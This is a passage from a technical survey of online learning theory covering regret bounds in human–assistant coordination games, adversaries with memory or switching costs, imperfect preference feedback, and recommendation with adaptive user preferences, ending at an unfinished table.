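For two or three signals, a better proof would not close the gap, because in this game a simple pair does meet the 63% standard against a nature that reacts. Both players run Hedge on the question of which preference to leave out, so the probability $w_i$ of leaving out preference $i$ is highest for preferences that have come up least often. The two preferences with the highest probabilities, $i$ and $j$, share a signal, and each of the others has its own. After the shared signal, the assistant names $i$ with probability

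$$\frac{1-w_i}{2-w_i-w_j}$$

and otherwise names $j$. The reward tells it which of the two was right, so both players always know the past preferences and compute the same probabilities.

A single player who controlled both policies could leave out one preference at random with Hedge's probabilities, and would be right about preference $i$ with probability $1-w_i$. The pair is right with at least $1/(2-w_i-w_j)$ times that probability. Since $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two largest of $M+1$ probabilities, their sum is at least $2/(M+1)$, so the factor is at least $(M+1)/(2M)$. The pair therefore earns at least that share of the best fixed pair's reward, apart from a term of order $\sqrt{T}$. The share is 75% for two signals, 66.7% for three, and 62.5% for four, and only the last is just below the standard. Other games with two or three signals may be harder than this one.

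### A draw that both players see and nature doesn't

The proof uses independence only once, to write the chance of a correct answer as a sum of products. Suppose instead that the human and the assistant see the same random draw each round, and that nature must choose a preference before seeing the draw. The human and the assistant can use the draw to agree on one preference to leave out and a matching code for the rest. Nature chooses without knowing which preference is left out, so if all are equally likely to be, each has an $M/(M+1)$ chance of a correct answer. With three drinks, that chance is two-thirds, so no drink is limited to one-half.

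Leaving out each preference with equal probability gets around the proof but does not make regret sublinear. If nature picked tea every day, the best fixed pair would always be right, while these players would be right only two-thirds of the time. If the players instead use Hedge's probabilities to draw the preference they leave out, their expected regret is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(M+1)}$, even if nature reacts. For three drinks and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 23, whereas the expected regret without the shared draw is at least 167.

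Game theorists have measured this kind of loss for teams in general. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) compares a team whose members can synchronise their random choices, and so act as a single player, with one whose members must draw independently. The ratio of the payoffs that the two teams can guarantee is called the "price of uncorrelation", and the paper shows that it can be as high as $m$ for two teammates with $m$ actions each. In a single round of the drinks game, the guaranteed chances are two-thirds and one-half, so the ratio is only 4/3. With more signals, it rises toward 2 without reaching it.

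The players don't need a new shared draw each day. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) distinguishes teams that share randomness only at the start of a game from teams that share it at every step. In the assistance game, a secret list of 1,000 random numbers agreed at the start would last 1,000 rounds if the players use each number only once. Even a short secret key might be enough. In a related repeated game, *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) replaces the players' truly random functions with pseudorandom ones, and the opponent gains only a negligible amount.

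Such a secret has to stay hidden from whatever drives the preferences. If the preferences react because the user herself reacts, and she also presses the buttons, she has to know the code to use it, so she must form her wish before she learns the day's code. For example, the assistant could draw a code and display it on a screen as labels for the two buttons, and she would then press the button that matched her wish, if one did. The model doesn't allow this, because the assistant can't show its policy before the human signals.

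### Coordinating through past moves

A pair doesn't need a secret agreement if nature can't watch it play. Suppose the drinks game lasts a million days, which the players divide into 5,000 blocks of 200. At the start of each block, the human privately draws a drink to leave out, using Hedge's probabilities based on the wishes in earlier blocks. She uses her button presses on the first two days to signal which drink she drew, and both players follow the matching code for the other 198 days.

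If the wishes are fixed in advance, they don't depend on her draw, so the draw works as well as a shared secret one. The announcements cause at most 10,000 wrong drinks. Choosing which drink to leave out adds at most about 10,400 to the expected regret, so the total is at most about 0.02 per day.

A nature that reacts can read the same announcement before it chooses the wishes. On each of the next 198 days it picks the drink that the code leaves out, so the pair is right on at most 10,000 days out of a million. The best fixed pair would have been right on at least 666,666, so the regret is more than 656,000. An oblivious nature cannot do this because it has fixed the wishes before the human draws, even though she uses the same algorithm and presses the buttons just as openly.

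Some pairs do no better when nature is oblivious. In the six-day example, the codes depended only on past wishes, so nature could have simulated the pair and written down the same six wishes before the first day. The same is true of the Hedge pair that shares a signal between the two rarest preferences. A pair can do better against a fixed list only if its codes depend on random draws that both players know and that nature couldn't have known when it wrote the list.

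Research on bandit problems with several cooperating players had already found this divide. In the game that Bubeck, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, study, Alice and Bob each pick an action every round, and both lose 1 if they pick the same one. Their adaptive adversary for three actions uses two tricks:

- If either player is going to take some action with probability at least 3/4, the adversary gives that action a loss of 1 and the others a loss of 0.
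- Otherwise, there must be an action that both players take with probability at least 1/8. The adversary sets all losses to zero and lets them collide, which happens at least one time in 64 and costs both of them 1.

An adaptive adversary can force regret of at least $T/32$ on two players who share no randomness. As in the assistance game, the adversary exploits the product of two independent probabilities. Against an oblivious adversary, Bubeck and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of actions, if the players are told when they collide.

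Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, shows that the players can keep regret low even when they are not told about collisions, so that a collision looks exactly like an action that pays nothing. The players start with a public table in which each row is a complete random schedule for the game. After the adversary has fixed the rewards, one player privately draws a row number and gradually conveys it to the others through its choice of actions, including deliberate collisions. The players then use that row as their shared source of randomness. The adversary may know the whole table, as long as it cannot predict the row number when it fixes the rewards. With the number of players fixed, regret grows as $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ actions, apart from logarithmic factors. Gan notes that the result requires an oblivious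 adversary, since the earlier lower bound rules out anything similar against an adaptive one.

An intermediate case is an opponent that sees only part of what happens. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) revisits a repeated game between a team and such an opponent, which Gossner and Tomala analysed in 2007. The opponent gets only an imperfect signal of the team's moves, so the team can build up a correlation that the opponent can't fully see. The theorem on assistance games doesn't cover this case, because the draws might no longer be independent given what nature has seen.

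### Why steady codes are easy targets

The steady code helps the pair when preferences are fixed in advance, but when nature chooses them in reaction, the same code can make the pair do far worse than the theorem requires.

Suppose the two players' policies change in at most $S$ rounds. Each day, nature looks at the previous day's code and picks a preference that it leaves out. Unless the code has just changed, the reward is zero, so the pair is right at most $S+1$ times and

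$$R_T\ge\frac{M}{M+1}\,T-S-1.$$

With only two signals, 1,000 rounds and 50 changes, the regret is at least 615, compared with 167 from the theorem. The weaker standard no longer helps either, because 63.2% of the benchmark is at least 421, which makes the approximate regret at least 370.

This applies most directly to the version where the human announces each new plan and the assistant follows it until the next announcement. In the version without prior agreement, the assistant keeps experimenting, so its choice of drink isn't fully predictable. But while the human's code stays the same, at least two of the three drinks share a button. Nature can pick whichever of those two the assistant is less likely to serve, so the pair is right at most half the time.

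Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare their theorem to Altschuler and Talwar's result for a learner with a switching budget. The comparison best fits steady pairs, which lose because nature can predict them. The theorem also covers pairs that change both policies every day without penalty. These pairs still can't give every preference a chance above 1/2, because neither player knows what the other has just drawn.

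### What the theorem implies about people

The theorem is a worst-case result over games as well as over nature, and in its example the user has fewer signals than possible wishes. A user who can type "juice" isn't in that position, but she would be if she had more kinds of request than the interface could express, or if her requests were so brief that the assistant couldn't tell several wishes apart.

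Assistance regret holds the realised preferences fixed, so linear regret here doesn't mean that the players did worse than they would have with a fixed code. If they had used one fixed code in the six-day example, every day nature would have picked the drink that the code left out, and they would never have been right. The pair that got 2.3 drinks right in expectation therefore did better than any fixed code would have. If we measure regret the way policy regret does, the pair's regret is $-2.3$.

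Under the theorem, a designer can't promise that an assistant and its user will approach the performance of the best fixed code no matter how the user's wishes develop, unless the promise excludes this kind of reaction or allows for a hidden shared draw.

In the proof, nature chooses the preference that the pair currently serves worst. A similar pattern can arise in practice without any hostility. On a help line with a fixed menu, callers whose problems fit the menu get an answer and don't call back, while the others try again the next day, so requests that the menu leaves out make up a growing share of the calls. A person who tests an assistant for weaknesses does something similar on purpose when she follows each failure with more questions of the same kind.

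Even these cases differ from the proof. In the proof, Nature responds to the probabilities that the players are about to use, which it can calculate because it knows both algorithms. A caller or a tester knows only how the assistant has behaved so far. This difference hardly matters if the assistant changes slowly, because its past behavior is then a good guide to what it will do next, but if it changes quickly, its users are reacting to a code that is already out of date.

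A reaction that depends only on the record can also be easy to learn. Suppose a user always wants the drink she has gone longest without. If a fixed code brings only tea and coffee, she will soon want juice every day and never get it, as in the proof. But an assistant that serves the three drinks in rotation will be right every day, without looking at the buttons. The best fixed pair would be right on only two days out of three against the same wishes, so the regret is negative. Her wishes depend heavily on what she has been served, but she follows a rule that an assistant can discover, and she doesn't change it once the assistant has learned it.

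Other common patterns don't resemble the proof's adversary. Someone whose tastes change with the seasons or her mood isn't responding to the assistant. Someone who grows to like whatever she usually gets is responding to it, but her tastes move toward the drinks that the code already covers, so after a while a fixed code for tea and coffee will rarely fail her.

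## Limiting how far preferences can react

If one early offer can permanently change a person's wishes, no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret. The guarantee becomes possible if her reactions are limited, for example if she forgets old offers after a while, objects only to changes, or never strays far from a stable preference. How fast an assistant can learn depends on which of these limits applies.

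### Holding one action for a block

Suppose the user's response depends on the current offer and the last $m$ offers. Arora and colleagues give her time to forget earlier offers before they judge an action. They divide the $T$ rounds into blocks of $\tau > m$ rounds. At the start of each block, an ordinary bandit algorithm such as Exp3 picks an action, and the learner repeats it until the block ends. The algorithm then receives the average loss over the block and treats the block as one round. Against tit-for-tat, blocks have the same effect as the long phases in de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm, so Exp3 learns to cooperate.

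Let $R(J)$ be the algorithm's bound on ordinary regret over $J$ rounds against an adaptive adversary. The policy regret of the version with blocks is then at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary fixed action $y$.

1. Over $T/\tau$ blocks, the learner's average losses add up to at most $R(T/\tau)$ more than if it had secretly played $y$ in each block. Multiplying by $\tau$ turns averages into totals and gives the first term.
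2. In the secret benchmark, the adversary enters each block remembering what the learner really did. After $m$ rounds of $y$, it remembers nothing but $y$, so the losses are the same as if the learner had played $y$ from the start. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block can differ, by at most 1 each, and over all the blocks this adds at most $Tm/\tau$.
3. If the blocks don't fill the game exactly, fewer than $\tau$ rounds remain at the end, and they add at most $\tau$.

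With $K=2$ actions, a million rounds, blocks of 100 rounds and a memory of 5, there are $J=10{,}000$ blocks. Arora and colleagues use the bound $\sqrt{7JK\ln K}$ for Exp3, which is about 312 here. The policy regret is therefore at most about $31{,}200+50{,}000+100$, or roughly 81,000. Against an oblivious adversary, Exp3 wouldn't need blocks, and the same formula would give about 3,100.

Most of the 81,000 comes from the five rounds at the start of each block, so longer blocks would be better. The best length, about 218 rounds, reduces the bound to 69,000. A designer who doesn't know $m$ can't work out this length. For that case, Arora and colleagues suggest 47 rounds, which gives a bound of 128,000. Knowing $m$ also lets the learner leave the first $m$ losses of each block out of the average. The averages then don't depend on earlier blocks, so an algorithm with a guarantee only against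 oblivious adversaries is enough.

With a suitable block length, the bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, which matters a good deal in short interactions. Over 10,000 rounds with a memory of 5, even the best block length gives a bound of about 3,200, or 0.32 a round. A long memory also weakens the bound. If the user remembers the last 500 offers, the bound for a million rounds is about 325,000.

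The benchmark is still a single repeated action, so the bound guarantees little for the contrary tea drinker. An assistant that serves the same drink for 100 days at a time displeases her on at least 99 of every 100 days and still has no positive policy regret. Another version of the bound lets the benchmark change action up to $s$ times. It requires an algorithm with low tracking regret and raises the last term to $(s+1)\tau$, but a benchmark that kept pleasing her would have to change action every day.

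### The cost of finding out by switching

No algorithm can beat the $T^{2/3}$ rate in general, even when the user's only reaction is to dislike change. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this with a list of losses fixed in advance and an extra loss of 1 whenever the learner switches. This adversary has a memory of one round.

The list comes from a random walk. Each day, the loss from tea moves up or down by a random amount, typically about 1. The loss from coffee always differs from it by $T^{-1/3}$, and a coin toss before play decides whether coffee's loss is the higher or the lower one for the whole game.

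While the learner keeps serving tea, its losses follow a random walk that looks the same whether coffee is better or worse. It gets information about which drink is better only when it switches, because the loss then changes by the usual random step plus or minus the gap between the drinks. Over a million rounds the gap is 0.01, and the random step is about a hundred times as large. The learner therefore needs around $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ switches to find the better drink, which add 10,000 to its loss. If it switches far less often, it can only guess, and on average it serves the worse drink half the time, which adds $0.01\times500{,}000=5{,}000$. Over $T$ rounds, both figures are of order $T^{2/3}$.

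To make this precise, write $g$ for the gap and $N$ for the expected number of switches. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the learner's behavior can differ only slightly between the case where tea is better and the case where coffee is. The probability of any event changes by at most $g\sqrt{N}$. The expected regret is then at least

$$\frac{N}{2}+\frac{gT}{8}\left(1-g\sqrt{N}\right),$$

and with $g=T^{-1/3}$ no value of $N$ brings this below $T^{2/3}/10$. For a million rounds, the minimum regret is 1,000.

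The losses in this construction can drift far outside the range from 0 to 1 that most of the theory assumes. After a million steps of size 1, a random walk is typically about 1,000 away from where it began. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) fix this in *Bandits with Switching Costs* by using a different walk. The loss in round $t$ is the loss in an earlier round plus a random step, and they find the earlier round by writing $t$ in binary and changing its last 1 to a 0. Round 180 uses the loss from round 176, which uses the loss from round 160, then 128, then the starting value. The loss in round 180 is thus four random steps from the starting value instead of 180. In a million rounds, no loss is more than 20 steps from the starting value, so if the steps are small, the losses almost certainly stay between 0 and 1.

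Independent losses would also stay in range, but they would make the game easy. The learner could serve tea for a long stretch, then coffee for another, and compare the averages after a single switch. In the new walk, at most 20 of the rounds after any switch build directly on a round before it, so the learner learns little from each switch. This gives a lower bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

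The same paper shows that an adversary can make any bandit algorithm with ordinary regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ switch actions almost every round, again up to logarithmic factors. Arora and colleagues had wondered whether Exp3 might have low policy regret without blocks. It doesn't against a user who dislikes change, because the switches add up to nearly linear policy regret.

Simple blocks are not quite the best answer to switching costs, however. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, finds the exact rate for oblivious losses with a cost of 1 per switch, up to constant factors:

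$$\min\left\{T,\;\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\ln^{2/3}(2+T/K)}\right\}.$$

For two actions and a million rounds, the denominator is about 5.6. Gan's algorithm switches actions up to four times within each block, at random. It gives the most weight to losses just before and just after a switch, because the shared drift has had the least time to change between them. After a large loss, it sometimes tries another action for a few rounds. The exponent of $T$ is still $2/3$, so the improvement is modest.

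The slow rate depends on both bandit feedback and drifting losses. With full information, the learner would see the gap between tea and coffee on the first day, and the shrinking dartboard algorithm keeps regret near $\sqrt{T}$ for any oblivious losses with switching costs. If each day's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret can stay barely above order $\sqrt{T}$ even with bandit feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe an algorithm that achieves this by trying each remaining action in turn, in longer and longer stages, and dropping the ones that are clearly worse. With two drinks and a million rounds, it needs five stages and at most ten switches. A user who dislikes change is therefore hard to learn about mainly if her satisfaction also drifts for unrelated reasons, such as her health or workload.

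### Reactions that arrive late

Full information is much less useful when today's loss depends on yesterday's choice. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct an adversary with a memory of two rounds that sets today's loss to what the learner would have incurred yesterday in the switching game, regardless of today's action. Since every action has the same loss today, seeing all the losses reveals no more than seeing one, and the rate is $T^{2/3}$ again.

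They left open whether a memory of one round is enough for this. A small change to their construction shows that it is. Let $\ell_t$ be the losses from the switching game and set

$$f_t(x_{t-1},x_t)=\ell_t(x_{t-1})+\mathbf{1}[x_t\neq x_{t-1}],$$

where the last term is 1 if the learner switches and 0 otherwise. (Halving everything keeps the losses between 0 and 1.) The learner already knows what a switch costs, so feedback on every current action reveals only $\ell_t(x_{t-1})$. That is bandit feedback on yesterday's action, and the lower bound for the switching game applies.

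A learner would do better if it could see how the person would have responded after any history, including histories that didn't happen. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, call this counterfactual feedback and note that it brings the rate back to $\sqrt{T}$ for any fixed memory $m$. The learner can then run the shrinking dartboard algorithm on the losses that each action would have if repeated forever. Its real losses differ from these only in the $m$ rounds after it switches actions, which it seldom does. With two actions, a memory of 5 and a million rounds, this gives a bound of about 3,800, compared with 69,000 for the best blocks. To get this feedback in practice, an assistant would need a reliable model of its user.

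The table gives the slowest possible growth of policy regret with $T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of actions and the length of the memory. It updates the table Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues published in 2013 and adds a column for counterfactual feedback.

| Adversary | Bandit feedback | Full information | Counterfactual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
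| Oblivious, with a cost for switching | $T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Fixed memory of one or more rounds | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |

The last row is linear throughout because the adversary that punishes a first move does its damage before any feedback arrives.

These are worst cases for each kind of memory, and some reactions are easier to learn. The 2014 paper studies users whose loss combines the losses from recent offers by a rule that the learner knows. If the rule is linear, such as the average of the losses from today's and yesterday's offers, bandit feedback is enough for a rate of $\sqrt{T}$. The rate is $T^{2/3}$ if the rule takes the larger of the two losses, so that one bad offer spoils two days, or the smaller, so that the user forgives a bad offer after a good one. All three users remember only one previous round,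 so a designer who knows only the length of the memory can't tell which rate applies.

### A limit on total deviation

Some people never entirely forget, but their reactions are small or rare. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits the total size of the reactions rather than how long they last. The paper covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns from people's judgments about which of two behaviors is better.

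In each of $T$ rounds, the learner's behavior is compared with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's with probability $p_t^*$. The learner hears instead from $n$ sources, such as annotators or automated raters, and source $i$ prefers the learner's behavior with probability $p_t^i$. Each source has a deviation budget $\omega$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|p_t^i-p_t^*\right|\le\omega.$$

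The deviations can depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as their total stays within the budget. Regret here is the shortfall against the best policy, as scored by the ideal judge, so it isn't policy regret.

Shi and colleagues prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to $\omega$, using two situations that the learner can't tell apart. There are two actions, and $\Delta$ is the smaller of $\omega/T$ and 1/4. In one situation, the ideal judge prefers action 1 to the reference with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and action 2 with probability $1/2$. In the other, these probabilities are swapped. In both, every source's answer is a fair coin toss, regardless of what it is shown.

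A coin toss deviates from the ideal judge only when the learner takes the better action, and then by $\Delta$, so the total deviation is at most $T\Delta$, which is within the budget. The labels are the same in both situations, so averaged over the two, any learner takes the worse action half the time. Its expected regret is $T\Delta/2$, or $\omega/2$ as long as $\omega$ is no more than $T/4$. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 500, $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the regret is 250. Adding a thousand more sources wouldn't help, because their labels would also be coin tosses.

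More sources do help with ordinary noise. The full lower bound is of order $\max\{\sqrt{T/n},\,\omega\}$, and Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T/n}+\omega$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the problem. With 10,000 rounds and 100 sources, $\sqrt{T/n}$ is 10, so collecting more labels achieves little once $\omega$ is well above 10. (The abstract states the upper bound without conditions, but it holds only if the learner already knows how its actions affect its environment. Otherwise there is a further term of order $\sqrt{T}$, which more sources don't reduce.)

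The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where its estimates are still uncertain, since a biased label can do the most harm there. A standard method that pools all the labels and assumes they are unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$. With $T = 10{,}000$ rounds and a budget of $\omega = 10$, that is 1,000, ignoring constants, compared with at most 110 for the weighted method.

A similar budget also makes sublinear policy regret possible, and the argument is short. Suppose the losses come from an oblivious list plus the user's reactions. Take the largest change that her reaction makes to any action's loss in each round, and suppose these changes add up to at most $\omega$ whatever the learner does. Then the secret benchmark and the open one are each within $\omega$ of the list, so they are within $2\omega$ of each other, and

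$$P_T\le R_T+2\omega.$$

For two actions, a million rounds and a budget of 5,000, Exp3 without blocks has a policy regret of at most about 13,100. Some dependence on $\omega$ is again unavoidable, because an adversary could punish a first move for $\omega$ rounds and then stop, which would make the policy regret at least $\omega/2$.

Sublinear regret requires the budget to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average deviation must shrink toward zero. A user whose reactions shift every loss by 0.01 doesn't meet this requirement, because her total deviation grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching 10,000 after a million. More experience won't remove the resulting loss per round, though it may be small enough to ignore.

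### What each limit assumes about a person

The memory limit assumes that after $m$ rounds of the same offer, earlier offers no longer matter. A designer can check this by comparing blocks of tea that followed coffee with blocks of tea that followed more tea, leaving out the first $m$ days of each. If satisfaction still differs, the memory is longer than $m$. The comparison is fair only if the order of the blocks is random, since the learner otherwise tends to serve coffee when tea has been going badly. The comparison also can't detect a first impression that never fades, because each person has only one first day. Detecting one would take many users, each given a random first offer.

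Switching costs with oblivious losses rest on a narrower assumption, that a change of drink annoys her only on the day it happens and by the same amount each time. If the annoyance lasts most of a week, she has a longer memory than the model allows. If her satisfaction falls the longer the assistant keeps to one drink, she is closer to the contrary tea drinker, and a learner that avoids switching will satisfy her even less. Dekel and colleagues motivate their work on switching costs partly with the example of websites that annoy users by changing their content too often. Users also tire of websites that never change, which the model doesn't account for.

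Under a deviation budget, her departures from a stable preference must become rarer or smaller over time. A designer who knew that preference could check this by adding up her departures. The total should level off, and if it kept growing at a steady rate, the assumption would be wrong. But her answers may be the only evidence of what the stable preference is. In the coin-toss example, her labels look like those of someone consistently indifferent between the two actions. To tell whether she is indifferent or her answers hide a real preference, the designer needs evidence from outside the interaction, such as what she chose before she began using the assistant.

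## Learning how preferences respond to past choices

A memory limit or a deviation budget bounds a user's reactions without describing them, and a description can be more useful. If her preferences respond to the past by a stable rule, as they do for the user who always wants the drink she has gone longest without, the assistant can try to learn the rule and plan around it. But it can observe her reactions only in the situations its own offers have led to.

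### Menus and memory

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a platform that shows a user $k$ of its $n$ items in each round, such as five films out of a thousand. She picks one. Her memory $v$ records what share of her past choices went to each item, and a fixed rule turns this memory into a score $s_i(v)$ between 0 and 1 for every item. From a menu $K$, she picks item $i$ with probability

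$$\frac{s_i(v)}{\sum_{j\in K}s_j(v)}.$$

If a thriller has a score of 0.8 and a documentary 0.4, she picks the thriller two-thirds of the time. The platform doesn't know the rule at the start. It sees what she picks and receives a reward for that item, such as advertising revenue. An adversary sets the rewards and may change them every round.

The platform can influence her choice but can't make it for her. Regret is measured by the platform's own reward, so low regret doesn't mean that she is satisfied. Agarwal and Brown add a diversity requirement: her choices over the whole game must have at least a certain entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

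### Two benchmarks that rule out sublinear regret

Agarwal and Brown prove that the platform cannot reach two natural benchmarks, even if it knows the rule exactly and every score is a linear function of her memory.

One benchmark is the best mix of choices the platform could produce from an evenly spread memory, repeated every round. Suppose there are many genres and two items per menu. When her memory is evenly spread, every genre scores about 0.5. As the share of thrillers in her memory grows, the score of documentaries falls toward zero, while the other genres stay at 0.5 or above. Each thriller she chooses gives a reward of 1/22 in the first 500 rounds and nothing afterward. Each documentary gives nothing at first and 1 in the last 500 rounds. A steady mix of half thrillers and half documentaries would give a total reward of $11.4+250=261.4$.

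The platform can't sustain this mix. If she picks thrillers in half of the first 500 rounds, the documentaries' score drops to about 0.25. Even if every later menu includes a documentary, she picks it only a third of the time at first and at most 43% of the time by the end. The proof covers every possible plan by splitting them into two cases:

- If thrillers make up at most a third of her early choices, they earn at most 7.6. Documentaries earn at most 250 later, for a total of 257.6.
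- If thrillers make up more than a third, they earn at most 22.7, but documentaries can then make up at most 5/11 of her later choices. The total is at most 250.

The regret is therefore at least about 3.8 over 1,000 rounds, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. (The published proof gives twice this figure for the first case, but this error doesn't affect the conclusion.) Knowing all the rewards in advance wouldn't prevent this regret, because the two cases cover every sequence of menus. The regret arises because the benchmark ignores how the mix would change her memory.

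The other benchmark is the best fixed way of choosing menus, and it does count the menus' effect on her memory. The obstacle is that the platform must commit too early. The original example leaves most values open, but the ones below are consistent with it. A soap opera and foreign films are both acquired tastes, each with a score of 0.1 plus 0.4 times its share of her past choices. Comedies and all other options each have a score of 0.1 plus 0.4 times the share of her past choices that were not the soap. For 1,000 rounds, comedies and the soap each give the platform a reward of 0.1, and everything else gives 0. In the next 500 rounds, either every reward is 0, or foreign films give 1, the soap gives 0 and any other choice gives −1.

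If nothing earns a reward after the first 1,000 rounds, the platform earns 100 by showing comedies with the soap throughout. To earn close to 100, it must show this menu almost all the time, so the user has hardly any experience of foreign films after 1,000 rounds. If foreign films then start to earn rewards, she picks them over the soap only a quarter of the time at first, and about 137 times in the next 500 rounds. The platform earns about 237 in total. If it had shown the soap with foreign films from the beginning, she would have picked each half the time, and the platform would have earned $50+250=300$.

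This resembles the adversary that punishes a first move forever, except that the user would come to like foreign films if she saw enough of them. The few hundred choices that remain are too few to outweigh the thousand earlier ones.

### A benchmark that stays within reach

The benchmark that works contains only mixes that the platform can produce from every possible memory. Write $\text{IRD}(v)$ for the set of mixes that it can produce from memory $v$ by choosing menus at random. Agarwal and Brown call the benchmark set EIRD, for "everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions":

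$$\text{EIRD}=\bigcap_{v}\text{IRD}(v).$$

A platform offers three drinks, two on each menu. Tea has a score of 1, while coffee and juice each have 0.5. The platform can make her choose each drink a third of the time by showing tea with coffee in 25% of rounds, tea with juice in 25%, and coffee with juice in 50%. If under some memory coffee's score fell to 0.2 and the others were 1, she would pick coffee at most a sixth of the time, even if it were on every menu, so an even mix would not belong to the set. It does belong if all three scores always stay between 0.5 and 1.

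The platform can produce these mixes whatever has happened before, so their value doesn't depend on her history. The secret benchmark of ordinary regret and the open benchmark of policy regret are therefore the same if the rewards are fixed in advance.

Against the best mix in this set that also meets the diversity requirement, Agarwal and Brown give an algorithm with regret of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of items. Over a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,600. The result has two main conditions:

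- Every item's score must always be at least $k^2/n$. With menus of five from a thousand films, that is 0.025. With two drinks from three it would be 4/3, which is impossible, so the result is for large catalogs.
- The rule must come from a class that the platform can learn by observing scores in a small region of possible memories. Low-degree polynomials qualify, because their values near one point determine them everywhere. Typical neural networks, which are built from many separate linear pieces, don't.

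The algorithm first shows her the items she has picked least, until her memory is nearly even. It then steers her memory to several nearby points and pauses at each one to show overlapping menus, which reveal the items' relative scores. Her memory hardly changes during a pause because the new choices are few compared with the old ones. The algorithm estimates the whole rule from these scores. In the remaining rounds, it uses a bandit form of gradient descent to choose a target mix and works out which menus will produce it. It drops a target once her memory has been in any state from which no menus could produce that target.

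The benchmark can be weak. If all scores are equal and menus have five items, no film can account for more than a fifth of her choices. If some memory would lower a film's score to 0.025 and raise the others to 1, that film's share in the benchmark is at most 0.6%, however high its reward. Agarwal and Brown show that if every score has a high enough minimum, the set contains a close approximation to every sufficiently even mix. They see this as an argument for diverse recommendations, because keeping her choices varied helps the platform avoid tastes that would be hard to reverse.

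### Why a long memory is slow to explore

Without the condition about small regions, learning the rule can take exponentially long. Even a platform with the unusual power to dictate her choice in every round and read her scores directly would see only the scores for her current memory, and a memory that weighs all past choices equally becomes harder to change as choices accumulate.

Suppose 800 of her first 1,000 drinks were coffee. To see how she behaves when coffee makes up only 30% of her memory, the platform must wait 1,667 more days without coffee, until those 800 are 30% of the total. Going back to 80% takes another 6,667 days of only coffee.

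In general, suppose an item's share must fall from $v_j$ to $v'_j$ after $t$ rounds. The number of times she has picked it can't go down, so the new total $t'$ must satisfy $t'v'_j\ge t\,v_j$. If the share falls by $d$, then

$$\frac{t'}{t}\ge\frac{v_j}{v'_j}=1+\frac{d}{v'_j}\ge 1+d.$$

(The published proof has the last sign reversed.) Each move multiplies the number of rounds by at least $1+d$, so visiting $m$ memories that all differ by at least $d$ takes at least $(1+d)^{m-1}$ rounds. When $d = 0.5$, that is about 2,200 rounds for 20 memories and 7.4 million for 40.

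The same argument gives a stronger bound. A share that falls by $d$ can't end above $1-d$, so each move multiplies the number of rounds by at least $1/(1-d)$. With a separation of 0.5, the factor is 2 instead of 1.5, and the figures become about 524,000 and 550 billion.

### Letting old choices fade

Most people give a film they saw last night more weight than one they saw ten years ago. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) therefore multiplies the weight of all older choices by a fixed factor after each round. With a factor of 0.99, memory mostly reflects the last 100 or so rounds. Coffee's share of her memory then takes 98 days to fall from 80% to 30% and 125 days to rise back, however long she has used the platform.

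Their first improvement removes the need for a special class of rules, provided the scores are smooth, meaning that a small change in memory changes them only a little. This improvement doesn't depend on fading. The new algorithm pauses from time to time to re-estimate the scores near her current memory. It never learns the whole rule, so it doesn't need to visit the distant memories behind the exponential lower bound. If the horizon is about $T^c$ rounds, regret against EIRD is of order $T^{1-c/4}$. For a million rounds, that is about 31,600 if nothing fades and 178,000 if the horizon is 1,000 rounds. Faster fading makes learning harder here because the estimates go out of date sooner.

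Fading memory does help the platform reach mixes outside EIRD if her preferences follow her habits. Agarwal and Brown call preferences "scale-bounded" if each item's score stays within a constant factor of its share in her memory, plus a small allowance so that new items have some chance of being picked. The platform can then lead her by small steps to almost any mix, including one where she picks the most profitable item nearly every time. Regret is of order $T^{1-c/2}+T^{1/2+c/2}$, which is lowest at $c=1/2$, where it is $T^{3/4}$. If the memory horizon is much longer, her memory changes too slowly for the platform to respond when the rewards change, and if it is much shorter, her memory changes too fast to measure. The full bound also contains the fourth power of the number of items, so with ten items and all other constants set to 1, it exceeds the number of rounds until $T$ reaches $10^{16}$.

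Without an assumption of this kind, going beyond EIRD is computationally hard. Even if the platform knows the rule and the rewards never change, no fast algorithm can reliably come close to the best mix the platform could sustain, unless RP = NP. The proof encodes the problem of finding the largest group of guests no two of whom are enemies. Each guest is an item, and a user's memory represents a proposed guest list. Only one item gives a reward, and its score grows with the size of the list as long as the list contains no enemies. Finding the best memory would then solve the guest problem, which is hard even to approximate.

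The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the number of items.

| How long choices count | Main assumption about preferences | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
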